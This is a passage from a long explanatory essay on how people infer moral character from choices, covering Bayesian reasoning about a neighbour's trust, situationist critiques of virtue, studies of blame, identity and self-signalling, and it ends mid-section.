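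Participants gave extra weight to reports that contradicted the early ones, and did so somewhat more when a good start turned bad. Li and colleagues had predicted that they would cling to their first impressions. Someone who thinks the employee is changing might reasonably weigh the reports this way. A model that simply gave more weight to recent reports predicted the ratings much less well, so participants were apparently reacting to the contrast and not just forgetting the first few days. The researchers built their models after seeing their prediction fail, so the explanation is more tentative than the pattern. In the second experiment, participants treated a house much as they had treated the employee. Since nobody thinks a house has reformed, the effect may have little to do with morality.

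### Getting better and getting worse

The psychologists Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien studied how much good or bad behaviour it takes before people decide that someone has changed, which is a different judgement from averaging her conduct. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes their experiment about Barbara, an office worker who sometimes held doors and paid compliments, and sometimes jumped queues and spread gossip. Participants imagined her behaviour improving or deteriorating, and judged how many weeks this would have to last before she had really changed. A few bad acts convinced them that she had become worse, but it took many good ones to convince them that she had become better. They gave her no extra credit for merely ceasing to be unpleasant.

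The wallet figures produce a similar asymmetry, so the judgment of Barbara may be less harsh than it seems. If the neighbour is 86 per cent sure that Ana is honest, one unseen theft lowers that to about 30 per cent. If he is only 14 per cent sure, it takes two unseen returns to raise that above 50 per cent. People who gossip also hold doors open, so holding a door open is weak evidence that someone has stopped being a gossip. Barbara's judges saw as many good acts as bad ones, but the good acts may have been weaker evidence.

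Siegel (2018) found that people's beliefs about badly behaved strangers were more uncertain than their beliefs about well-behaved ones, and therefore changed more easily. Keeping an open mind is useful because decent people make mistakes, and someone who writes them off too soon loses a friend. This seems to be the opposite of the previous finding, but the two may be compatible because the questions differ. A participant could think slightly better of Barbara each week without yet concluding that she had changed as a person.

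Observers also change their opinion of someone when they learn that an old act was not what it seemed. Suppose the neighbour learns that Ana kept the first wallet because a policeman had asked her to hold it until he arrived. Ana hasn't improved, because she never stole anything. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found that when people receive facts that reframe earlier conduct, they revise their judgments more readily for the better than for the worse, partly because such facts lead them to attribute the conduct to outside causes.

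Observers also have expectations about how a wrong act will affect the person who commits it. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, told 302 adults about a schoolboy who had never cheated before and was thinking of cheating in an exam. In one version he decided not to. In another he wrote notes on his palm, but sweat smeared the ink and he couldn't read them. In the third he could still read them, and he cheated. Participants then rated, on a nine-point scale, how good a person he had been a year earlier and would be a year later.

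| What the boy did | A year earlier | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Decided not to cheat | 7.05 | 7.10 |
| Tried and failed | 6.07 | 5.63 |
| Cheated | 5.85 | 5.24 |

These participants seem to have readily accepted both the evidential and the constitutive claim. They thought the cheat had already been a worse person than the boy who decided not to cheat, so they treated the cheating as evidence of what he was like beforehand. They also expected him to be even worse afterwards. The expected decline was not reliably smaller for the boy with the smeared notes, which suggests that observers think much of the harm to character comes from trying to cheat.

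In another of these experiments, a woman called Paige took money from a sleeping passenger's bag on a bus. Participants thought she was more likely to steal again a year later than a week later. Nobody had noticed the theft, so they can't have been thinking of the effects of punishment or a bad reputation. Anderson and colleagues argue that observers expect a wrongdoer to feel less guilt each time. However, some of the effects are small. When a man punctured the tyres of a badly parked car, participants expected him to behave worse in future than in the past, but their ratings of his character did not differ reliably. The researchers also don't claim that observers' expectations are accurate.

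### How a known record affects judgments of a new act

If the neighbour already thinks Ana is a thief, he may give her less credit for a good deed than he would give a stranger. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, asked people about Leonard, who sees a child crying because her kitten is inside a burning building, runs in on impulse and saves it. Participants rated how moral this was on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, with 68 participants, the average was 6.22 when they knew nothing else about Leonard, 6.46 when he worked for an organisation that helps homeless people, and 5.44 when he had raped and assaulted seven women. The gap between the unknown man and the rapist was smaller, about half a point, when 247 other people each judged one of the two.

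Suspicion that the rapist wanted something from the child probably does not explain the effect. In a further experiment with 314 people, 84 per cent of those who judged him believed that he had no ulterior motive, and the effect remained when the rest were excluded. Protzko and Schooler also found that the worse a man's past, the less credit people gave him for a good deed, but that people judged a bad deed just as bad when a good person did it.

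Participants' lower ratings of Leonard's rescue make sense if they took "how moral was it?" to include how far the rescue came from goodness in him. This fits Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and acting as a just person does. If participants were rating only the rescue, Leonard's crimes were irrelevant, and it seems unfair to give him less credit than another man who did the same thing for the same reason.

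Blame can also depend on a person's record even when observers have worked out that record for themselves. Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, showed participants a series of choices between making more money and giving a stranger fewer painful electric shocks. The good deciders demanded £2.43 for each extra shock they inflicted, and the bad ones only £0.40. The researchers programmed both to make the same choice often, so that they could directly compare how participants judged it. The consequences of a choice affected participants' blame or praise more when they had come to think badly of the decider.

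Psychologists disagree about why character matters to blame. Some think it matters only as evidence of what someone intended. If a man walks out of a shop without paying for his ice cream, a reputation for dishonesty suggests that he did it on purpose. Others think people blame the person rather than the act, so any serious fault counts against him. In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues combine the two views in a "two-channel" model. They think character is evidence of intention but also affects blame directly, if the fault is relevant to the wrong.

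To isolate the direct effect of character information on blame, researchers told 151 people that Jim had either taken his flatmate's ice cream or spoiled a television programme for him, and whether he had done it deliberately or by accident. Participants rated how much he was to blame, then learned that he had a relevant virtue or vice, such as honesty or dishonesty, and could revise their rating by up to three points either way. Learning of the vice raised blame by 1.76 points on average, while learning of the virtue lowered it by 0.52.

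Puzzlingly, the effect was about as large when the harm was accidental, though dishonesty does not explain an accident. Some participants may have privately doubted that the harm was accidental, but their ratings of intention did not account for the change in blame. They may also have revised their answers because the researchers gave them new information and invited them to. A second study, of 159 people, makes the second explanation less likely. These participants revised their blame when they learned that the wrongdoer was selfish or selfless, but not reliably when they learned that he was dirty or clean, although other participants had rated dirtiness as just as undesirable as the relevant vices.

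The model may apply only to small wrongs. Honest people sometimes take ice cream that isn't theirs, but few participants would believe that an otherwise kind man had deliberately killed his flatmate's cat. Murray and colleagues think that blame for small wrongs can be a way to ask someone to become a better person. If Jim is habitually dishonest, his flatmate has a reason to talk to him about his dishonesty in general and not only the ice cream, though this would be pointless if Jim's character were fixed.

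### Moral change and being the same person

People sometimes say that a friend who has changed morally is no longer the same person. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most essential to identity, the self and the soul. Participants considered moral traits the most essential. They also considered memories fairly important, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, but gave perception and simple mental abilities about as little importance as physical traits.

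*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) then studied real changes. The study recruited 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) (Association for Psychological Science, *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*). ALS mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison. Frontotemporal dementia can make people dishonest or otherwise damage their moral conduct, and families of people with this disease were the most likely to feel that the patient was no longer the same person. Across the diseases, moral change was the main predictor of this feeling. Memory loss had no measurable effect. Language loss had some effect, but less than moral change did (Medical Xpress, 2015).

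The more a patient seemed to have become someone else, the more the relationship had suffered, and this perceived change of identity statistically accounted for the disease's whole effect on the relationship. But the same relatives reported the moral change, the change of identity and the state of the relationship, so one feeling may have influenced all three answers. For example, a wife whose husband has become cold and deceitful may answer each question out of grief.

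The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that participants in such studies mean similarity, not numerical identity. People who say that a man is "not the same person" since his divorce still expect him to repay the money he borrowed before it. In an earlier study, Nichols and a colleague had found that people answer differently when they have to decide who is who in a story. In one story, surgeons move Jim's brain into another man's body, and people think the patient is still Jim only if his memories survive.

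One reply is that the direction of the change matters. People are more inclined to say that a man is no longer the same person if he goes from kind to cruel than if he goes from cruel to kind, even though the amount of change is the same. If they were thinking only about overall similarity, they should treat the two cases alike. A weaker reply is that identity comes in degrees. Strohminger and Nichols point to evidence that people think someone can partly survive a change, and Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) also treat the role of morality in identity as a matter of degree. This doesn't settle much, since similarity comes in degrees too.

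If Starmans and Bloom were right, the constitutive claim would be only slightly weaker, because it too is normally about what kind of person someone is. Participants thought moral traits mattered most to this.

### The belief in a good true self

People may treat the two directions differently because they believe that everyone has a "true self" and that it is good. On that view, the kind man who becomes cruel has moved away from who he really is, while the cruel man who becomes kind has come closer to it. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) review evidence that people in many cultures hold this belief about themselves and others. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* notes that it is shared even by Russians, who have a reputation for misanthropy, and by Tibetan Buddhists, whose doctrine denies that there is a self. People also see many non-human things as good in essence, so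 the belief may come from a general habit of attributing hidden essences to things.

The belief that people have a good true self is hard to reconcile with some of the other findings. Barbara's judges were slow to believe she had improved, which is odd if they thought she was good underneath. They may have distinguished between what she was really like and how she was likely to behave soon. Murray and colleagues also asked 351 people how far taking the ice cream reflected the kind of person Jim was "deep down inside". Their answers partly explained why people blamed him more if he was usually dishonest. So people seem to assume by default that someone's true self is good, but they can give up that belief when they hear enough bad things about the person.

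Hegel would have disliked the belief for the same reason he disliked physiognomy, since it appeals to something inside a person that conduct cannot refute. Marek, who kept every wallet he found for thirty years and then returned one, could at least point to a deed. A hopeful friend might say that he had finally shown his real self, and might be right to encourage him, but would be wise to see him return a few more wallets before lending him money.

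## Whether decisions are reliable evidence of character

The neighbour's calculations about Ana used invented figures in which honest people and opportunists behave very differently when they think nobody is watching. If the two groups actually behave similarly, he can reason correctly from those figures and still be wrong about her. In the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that observers constantly make this kind of mistake.

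### The situationist argument

Harman claimed that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the ordinary sense. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, was more cautious. His doubts were about traits as broad as honesty or compassion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone with a broad trait such as honesty will behave honestly in many different situations, including some that make it fairly hard.
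2. When psychologists observe people systematically, they find that honesty in one situation is only weakly related to honesty in another, and that trivial changes in a situation often change what people do.
3. So few people have broad traits.
4. So observers who infer such a trait from someone's conduct are usually wrong.

The classic evidence that moral behaviour is only weakly consistent across situations comes from Hartshorne and May, who tested children's honesty in the 1920s. According to *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, the correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20. On the usual statistical assumptions, this means that the more honest of two children on one test has about a 56 per cent chance of being the more honest on the next, compared with 50 per cent if the results were unrelated.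 Roger Burton reanalysed some of the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency to honesty across the tests.

Most people expect far more consistency than this. Doris cites a study in which people estimated the chance that the more honest of two individuals in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. They typically said about 80 per cent, but the measured correlation of 0.23 implies a chance below 60 per cent.

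Ana's neighbour had the same problem. His figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between what a person does with one unseen wallet and what she does with another. To lower this to 0.20 without changing the overall rate of returns, we can suppose that honest people return a wallet with probability 0.88 and opportunists with probability 0.46. A return then raises his confidence that Ana is honest from 0.70 to 0.82 instead of 0.88, and a theft lowers it to 0.34 instead of 0.14. Her choice is still evidence of whether she is honest, but it is a good deal weaker. The correction may be too large, since two decisions about wallets are more alike than two different tests of honesty.

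### Seminarians, dimes and electric shocks

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) provides the best-known evidence that small things change conduct. The researchers sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped by the path, who was working for the researchers. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of Doris's later book, recounts that the researchers had told some students they were early, some that they were on time and some that they were late. Of the early students, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those on time and 10 per cent of the late students, some of whom stepped over the man.

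Some of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and Darley and Batson found that this made no significant difference to whether they helped. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and objected that this result was not good evidence that the parable had no effect. With only 40 students, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. The figure of 10 per cent is also uncertain, because it represents only one or two people.

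In another experiment that Doris describes, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a telephone booth. Of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin return, 14 helped her, but only one of the 25 others did. Two teams repeated the experiment in the 1970s and did not find the effect, so the original result is weak evidence.

*The Indispensability of Character* (2001), a reply to Harman, says that he relied mainly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 65 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts, though people whom Milgram asked to predict the result thought at most one or two per cent would.

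These experiments are stronger evidence that situations affect behaviour than that character has no effect. Darley and Batson observed each student once, so they could not tell whether the same students would have helped on another day. Being in a hurry also doesn't explain why 37 per cent of the students with time to spare walked past the man while the rest offered help. They may have differed in compassion, or some may have been preoccupied.

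The experiments do show that observers can badly misjudge what most people would do, and therefore misjudge how much an act reveals. A hurried student who stopped, or a participant who refused to give the shocks, showed more about himself than someone who acted as most people did.

Some followers of Aristotle reply that virtue is mainly a way of seeing what a situation requires, and that a hurried student might see this and still fail to act. But some of the students said afterwards that in their hurry they had not seen the scene as calling for a moral decision. Doris concludes that hurry can affect moral perception as well as action. He adds that it would be faint praise to say of a dead man that he had admirable moral perceptions but behaved no better than average.

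Harman also argued that people habitually overrate character and underrate circumstances when they explain what others do, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that this error pervades everyday judgments of people, and that the laboratory results have other possible explanations. The reply is reasonable, since a neighbour of many years has seen more of a person than someone reading a paragraph about a stranger. But it doesn't show that people usually judge character correctly, only that they may not be constantly wrong.

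### What more observations can and cannot do

Many psychologists answered the situationists by averaging. A single act depends on someone's mood, whether she is in a hurry, and what she happens to notice. Over many acts these influences tend to cancel out, while anything she brings to every situation remains. If any two acts correlate at *r*, the average of *n* acts correlates with the average of another *n* acts at:

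*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *n* acts is a less good guide to one further act, with which it correlates at:

*r* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

The following table starts from Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.20.

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many later acts | Correlation with one later act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
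| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

So twenty acts are an excellent guide to someone's average behaviour over the next twenty, but a poor guide to the next one. Even with unlimited observations, the correlation with a single later act could not exceed 0.45. An observer who knew two people's entire histories would have only about a 65 per cent chance of correctly predicting which of them would act more honestly next time.

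Doris knew about averaging and thought it did not save Aristotle's account of virtue, which says a virtuous person is reliable on each occasion, not just on average. Seymour Epstein, the psychologist who did most to defend averaging, admitted that predicting a particular act in a particular situation is "usually hopeless". The table supports both men. An employer filling a ten-year job mostly cares about average behavior, so Epstein's defense of averaging should reassure her. Someone who must trust a stranger once, with a child or their life savings, has more reason to worry about Doris's objection.

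More recent research has found greater consistency than Hartshorne and May did. The handbook chapter describes a study by Meindl and colleagues that followed college students for nine days. Students' honesty, compassion and fairness at one moment had correlations of 0.35 to 0.74 with the same traits later that day. When the researchers averaged the reports within each half of the study, the correlations between the halves rose to between 0.66 and 0.97. But the students reported their own behaviour, and anyone who thinks of herself as fair may report that she was fair throughout. Another team, which included Doris, avoided this problem by having people code recorded snippets of participants' speech for signs of empathy, gratitude, blame and condescension. They also found sizeable correlations, above 0.47.

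These results refute the claim that people have no lasting moral differences. They are weaker evidence against Doris, who expected people to behave consistently while their circumstances stayed the same. A student who spends nine days with the same friends and in the same classes meets few new situations.

### Narrow traits and rare virtues

Doris thinks people's traits are "local" and can be very narrow. A person might reliably help someone pick up dropped papers when she has just found a dime, and reliably not help when she hasn't. On this view, the neighbour can reasonably expect Ana to return the next wallet, but he should be slow to infer that she is honest about her taxes or with her husband.

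This warning is useful, but it is hard to know how narrow the traits are. If every change in a situation could involve a new trait, the neighbour could predict only behaviour he had seen before. A trait is more useful if it is defined by what the situation means to the person rather than by details such as a dime. If Ana is honest except when she is afraid of someone, she may return wallets and pay her taxes but lie to her bullying manager. Her behaviour looks inconsistent to anyone who doesn't know about the fear.

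Other defenders of Aristotle say that virtue is rare, so we should expect most people to fail these tests. The philosopher Lawrence Blum thinks very few people can be moral exemplars, though others may improve by reflecting on them. Doris grants that no experiment could rule out a few such people. But he points out that much of the appeal of Aristotle's ethics was that it seemed to describe what ordinary people could become with a good upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* notes that philosophers have not always made clear whether their accounts of character describe actual people or ideals.

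Defending the virtues by saying they are rare also makes them much harder for an observer to recognise. If only one person in twenty is honest in Aristotle's demanding sense, the neighbour should begin by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that Ana is. Seeing her return a wallet raises this only to 14 per cent, even with the generous likelihood ratio of 3.17 that he used at first.

Vranas (2004) argues more radically, in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, that most people would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others, and that such people are neither good, bad nor in between. A surgeon who is devoted to her patients and cruel to her children, for instance, is poorly described as moderately kind. Most people who know her would want to say where she is kind and where she isn't.

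Alfano agrees that most people lack robust virtues, but he recommends attributing virtues to them anyway, because people tend to live up to what others call them. He argues that adults become more generous when someone tells them they are generous. If he is right, the neighbour may have a good reason to tell Ana that she is honest, but that reason isn't evidence that she was already honest.

### Whether observers agree, and whether they are right

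Observers agree moderately well about people's character, which they would have no particular reason to do if they were only imagining it. The handbook chapter reports that people's ratings of their own honesty and humility correlate moderately with ratings by someone who knows them well. Acquaintances also tend to agree with one another about a person's general moral character and about separate traits such as fairness, compassion and temperance. The chapter attributes this agreement to character being both consistent and visible.

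Acquaintances can agree for other reasons, though. They may have gossiped, seen the person only at work, or believed the same flattering account she gives of herself. If ten colleagues all base their view of Ana on the same story, they have only one piece of evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when the observers have never met and know her from different parts of her life.

To find out whether a reputation is accurate, researchers would need to compare it with conduct that the raters had neither seen nor heard about. The studies of consistency offer some indirect evidence that reputations can be accurate. If what people did in one half of a study predicts what they did in the other, a reputation based on a fair sample of someone's acts should also predict her later conduct, on average. But neighbours rarely get a fair sample, because they see what people do in the street and repeat the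 scandalous parts. Even a fair sample would mislead Ana's neighbour if he misread her reasons in the same way each time.

### What people say they would do

Much of what people know about each other's moral views comes from conversation. Someone may say that she could never push a man in front of a runaway trolley, even to save five others, and her friends may conclude that she wouldn't. Psychologists have drawn similar conclusions from questionnaires.

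Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave 20 people a written version of the footbridge dilemma. Of these, 20 per cent said that pushing the man was acceptable, and 10 per cent said they would do it. Another 20 people faced the dilemma in virtual reality, standing on a footbridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five people on the track. A voice told them that they could push him and that it was their choice. Seventy per cent pushed him with a joystick within the ten seconds allowed.

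The people who pushed were different from those who answered in writing, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone acted against their own stated view. The voice may also have sounded encouraging, and everyone knew the man was a computer graphic.

The psychologist Dries Bostyn and his colleagues told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. Participants thought the choice was real, but no mouse received a shock. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. People given the same choice as a hypothetical were about twice as likely to spare the single mouse as those who thought it was real.

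Hospitals and armies that hope to select staff by asking about dilemmas should not be confident in the method. The mouse study is limited evidence against it, because sparing mice may be a poor guide to sparing people, and because the researchers were trying to predict a single act, which is difficult even from a long record of behaviour. But Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *To kill or not to kill*, reviewed 20 studies of measures of life-and-death moral decisions and judged only two measures sound, both of limited scope. They also found little research on how the measures relate to one another.

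### Observers who stand to gain

An observer may also stand to gain or lose from the decision he is judging. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, gave nearly 700 Americans a typing task and told each of them that they had made almost twice as many mistakes as another participant. A fictitious "decider" then divided a £1 penalty between the two. Participants rated his moral character higher when he unfairly took only 25p from them and 75p from the more accurate typist (an average of 4.35 on a seven-point scale) than when he fairly did the reverse (3.88).

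Telling participants about this bias beforehand and advising them to judge by fairness removed any reliable difference, with averages of 4.06 for the unjust decider and 4.32 for the just one. But when Lu and colleagues gave the same instruction in their fifth study, with 641 people and stories about cheats and bribe-takers, it did not work. They suggest that this was because the first study compared an unjust decider with a just one, whereas every character in the fifth had done wrong. A reminder about fairness may help people choose between a just person and an unjust one, but may not stop them from judging a cheat leniently when he is useful to them.

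Making people answer for their judgments did not reduce the bias either. In three studies with 2,239 participants, it was just as large among those who had to justify their ratings in writing or were told to expect a recorded interview. People who have to give reasons may look for ones that support what they already think, and in the second study those who had profited from the unfair decision considered it the fairer one. However, the participants were anonymous and online, so they may not have felt much pressure from the prospect of an interview.

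The bias was small in each study, at most about 0.4 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to reverse people's judgment of someone who has done something as bad as murder. It matters more in close cases, and many of the people who judge a manager, a politician or a relative have gained or lost by that person's decisions. Someone who wants to know whether a manager is fair would do well to ask both a person the manager promoted and a person the manager passed over.

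### Which tests a person ever meets

Even an impartial observer can judge people only by what they did in the situations they faced. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the term "circumstantial luck" for luck in which situations a person faces. He imagined a German who emigrated to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there harmlessly, but might have become a concentration camp officer had he stayed. A man who did become an officer might likewise have lived a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. People condemn the officer and not the emigrant, although neither man controlled the historical events that made their lives so different.

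Nagel's problem was about blame, but a related problem concerns evidence. The emigrant's clean record is weak evidence of what he would have done in Germany. Doris makes the general point that good conduct is a sign of virtue only if at least some of the situations put real pressure on a person to behave badly, and the emigrant faced no such pressure in thirty years of peaceful shopkeeping.

Passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that someone will act well later, either. Doris mentions Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis made it illegal. This was unusually good evidence of his character, since it was risky and unlikely to win him praise. He later became a war criminal at Auschwitz. According to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, whom Doris cites, doctors there could refuse to take part in atrocities without reprisals.

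In 1930, though, Nagel's emigrant shared at most a susceptibility with the future camp officer, and Milgram's results suggest that a great many people have it. To become an officer himself, he would have had to make many choices, perhaps beginning with joining the party. According to the constitutive claim, those choices would have changed him, so he did not already have an officer's character. The officer is still answerable for what he did, just as Williams thought that people must live with what they have done even when luck played a part.

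Luck can affect much smaller judgments. *What Do We Evaluate When We Evaluate Moral Character?* (Helzer and Critcher, 2018) describes an experiment about a military commander who could stop a terrorist attack with an air strike that would also kill an innocent person. Participants thought worse of him for ordering the strike if he could see the innocent person through a window than if he could see a terrorist leader. Their reaction is understandable, because a commander who sees his victim and gives the order anyway seems less responsive to human life. But the other commander might have given the same order with the same view, and he was judged less harshly because he happened not to face that choice.

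### What the neighbour may conclude

Suppose the neighbour is going away for a week and wonders whether to leave Ana his spare key. The three wallets she returned are good evidence that he can trust her with it, because an empty house is much the same temptation as a lost wallet. They are much weaker evidence of whether she would stand up to a bullying employer. To judge whether she is more honest in general than her sister, he would need to see each of them in ten or twenty situations of different kinds, and even then he could easily be wrong about which of them would tell the truth tomorrow.

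An observer can learn a lot about Ana from one act if few people would have done it in her place and he has a fair idea of why she did. If she stopped for an injured stranger when she was late for a job interview, he could conclude that she is readier to help than most people, but not that she is honest or that she would always stop. If he has lived beside her in peace and comfort for thirty years, he knows a great deal about how she behaves in those conditions, but not necessarily how she would behave in hardship.

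## How people read their own past choices, and what they do next

Ana has seen far more of her own conduct than the neighbour has. She knows that she handed in an umbrella at the station, and that she paid a restaurant bill without pointing out that it was too low. If she wonders whether she is honest, she may judge by what she has done, as the neighbour does. Her conclusion might then affect what she does with the next wallet, which would be one way for a choice to shape the person who made it.

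### Learning what one is like

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people partly learn their own attitudes by noticing how they behave. Someone who finishes a second plate of food may decide that she was hungrier than she thought. Bem called this self-perception and thought people depend on it most when their feelings are weak or unclear. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to moral conduct in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. A woman who gives to charity may infer that she is the kind of person who gives, and so give again. The effect should be stronger if the first gift required a sacrifice. It should also stay within one area of life, since thinking of herself as an environmentalist gives her a reason to recycle but no particular reason not to steal.

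In Augusto Blasi's account, once a person judges that it is up to her to do the right thing, her wish to be consistent with how she sees herself moves her to do it. Together, the two accounts describe a loop in which Ana returns a wallet, concludes that she is honest, and wants to live up to that conclusion next time. This loop resembles Aristotle's habituation, but it depends on Ana's opinion of herself.

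Ana also has evidence that the neighbour might miss, such as a struggle before returning a wallet. That struggle counts slightly against her honesty, so if she is candid with herself, she could do the right thing and think a little worse of herself afterwards.

### The value of a good self-image

If people judge themselves by their acts, they have a reason to choose acts that make them look good to themselves. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec called this self-signalling and described it with a formula, which in simple form is:

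value of an act = value of its outcome + weight × self-image the act supports

Suppose Ana, like the neighbour, starts out 70 per cent sure that she is honest. On his original figures, she would be 88 per cent sure after returning an unwatched wallet and 14 per cent sure after keeping it. If each percentage point of confidence is worth one unit to her, returning the wallet gives her 88 units, and keeping it gives her 14 units plus the value of the cash. So she returns the wallet if the cash is worth less than 74 units to her, even if she cares nothing for the owner.

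The gain depends on how sure she already is of her own character. Suppose instead that she kept the first wallet and has returned every one she has found since. The table shows what returning the next wallet is worth to her at each stage, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Returns since the theft | Her confidence now | If she keeps the next wallet | If she returns it | Value of returning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
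| None | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 33 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 59 |
| Two | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 73 |
| Three | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 67 |
| Four | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 44 |
| Five | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 20 |

Her first two returns strengthen the motive, because they give her a good opinion of herself that a theft would destroy. Later returns weaken it, because she becomes so sure of her honesty that she could steal once and still think well of herself. The same formula can therefore predict both moral consistency, in which one good deed leads to another, and moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed, as if it had given them permission. In a more elaborate model that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published in 2011, people's investment in a moral identity also rises and falls in this way.

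This calculation, however, assumes that opportunists return only 30 per cent of unwatched wallets, and opportunists may want to think well of themselves too. Suppose that those who would have kept the wallet value the cash at anything from 0 to 100 units, spread evenly. If a return is worth 74 units of self-image, about 74 per cent of them will return it. Opportunists as a group will then return 82 per cent of wallets, and someone who knows this can learn much less about themselves from returning one. The gain in self-image falls to 34 units, so some opportunists go back to keeping the money, which makes a return more informative again.

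On these assumptions, the process settles when opportunists return 66 per cent of wallets. Ana is then 77 per cent sure of her honesty if she returns the wallet and 26 per cent sure if she keeps it, so returning it gains her 51 units instead of 74. Returning the wallet is still evidence of her honesty, but weaker evidence, because she knows that people do it for the sake of their self-image.

Bodner and Prelec distinguished people who make this correction from people who take their own good deeds at face value. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people can fail to make it because they remember what they did better than why they did it. Even if Ana knew why she was returning the wallet at the time, a year later she may remember walking to the owner's house but not how much she enjoyed the thought of being the sort of person who would.

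### Cold water and strong hearts

In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people will choose an act because it indicates an outcome they want, even when they know it cannot cause that outcome. They asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. They then had the students exercise briefly and told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life. They told some students that people with the better type can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and others that they can stand it for less time. Then everyone put an arm in the water again.

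Most of the students changed their times in the direction that would suggest a healthy heart. Keeping an arm in cold water does not improve the heart, so they had only a diagnostic reason to do it (the act would be a good sign), not a causal one (the act would produce something good). Only nine students admitted trying to change their times, and few of these concluded that they had the better heart. The students who denied trying were much more likely to conclude that they had it. This is what we would expect if a good sign reassures only people who do not notice themselves producing it.

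The experiment was small, and its story about hearts is only distantly related to moral choice. In a related study, Quattrone and Tversky asked students to imagine an election. Students were more willing to vote if they believed the result depended on turnout among their own party's supporters than among voters with no party. One vote counts the same in either case, but a supporter may take her own vote as a sign that others like her will vote too.

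*A Response to Prelec* gives examples in which the outcome of an act favours doing it, but what the act would indicate about the person counts against it. A Calvinist, who believes that God has already decided whom to save, is tempted by a single pleasurable sin. The sin can't change God's decision, but committing it would suggest he is not among the saved. Someone who has given up smoking is tempted by a single cigarette, which would hardly affect his health but would be a bad sign about his resolve.

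The smoker has a better reason to abstain than the Calvinist does. Smoking one cigarette may revive the craving or make it harder to say no tomorrow, so it can affect what the smoker does later as well as being a sign of it. If Ana's honesty were as fixed as the Calvinist's fate, returning the wallet could only give her evidence that she is honest. But if Aristotle was right that acts form character, returning it also helps make her honest, which gives her a causal reason to do it. People often have both kinds of reason at once and may not be able to tell which is motivating them.

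### Moral self-indulgence

If Ana returns the wallet for the sake of her own honesty, she seems to be thinking about herself when she should be thinking about the owner, who may need the money for rent. This is so whether her reason is causal or diagnostic. Bernard Williams called it moral self-indulgence when people act out of concern for their own virtue instead of concern for others. A self-indulgent person deciding whether to help a friend thinks about how generous it would be, rather than what the friend needs. The self-signalling formula seems to imply that everyone's motives include this fault.

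Williams did not think every thought about oneself deserves the charge. Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I kept it" may just be expressing how wrong it would be to rob the owner. Her guilt would make no sense unless she already cared about what she had done to him. Concern for one's character can also motivate someone to act well when concern for others doesn't. A recovering liar who is too angry with her sister to care about her feelings may still tell her the truth because she does not want to become a liar again. It would be better if she cared about her sister, but her sister is still better off with the truth.

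Wanting to be honest also differs from wanting to believe that one is honest. Suppose somebody offers Ana a pill that will make her completely confident of her honesty and erase her memory of the wallet. If all she wants is the self-image in the formula, she should take the pill and keep the cash, because she would then have both the money and 100 units of confidence. The pill won't help her if she wants to be honest. Williams's charge is strongest against someone who would take it. Most people would probably find the offer repellent, which suggests that the formula leaves out something they care about, though it may still predict what they do in ordinary situations.

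### Moral identity and conduct

Blasi's theory predicts that people who care more about being moral will behave better. The usual measure of how much people care is a questionnaire that Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published in 2002. It lists nine traits, including being caring, fair, honest and kind, and respondents imagine someone who has them. They then answer questions about how important it is to them to have these traits, and how much their clothes, hobbies and other activities show people that they do.

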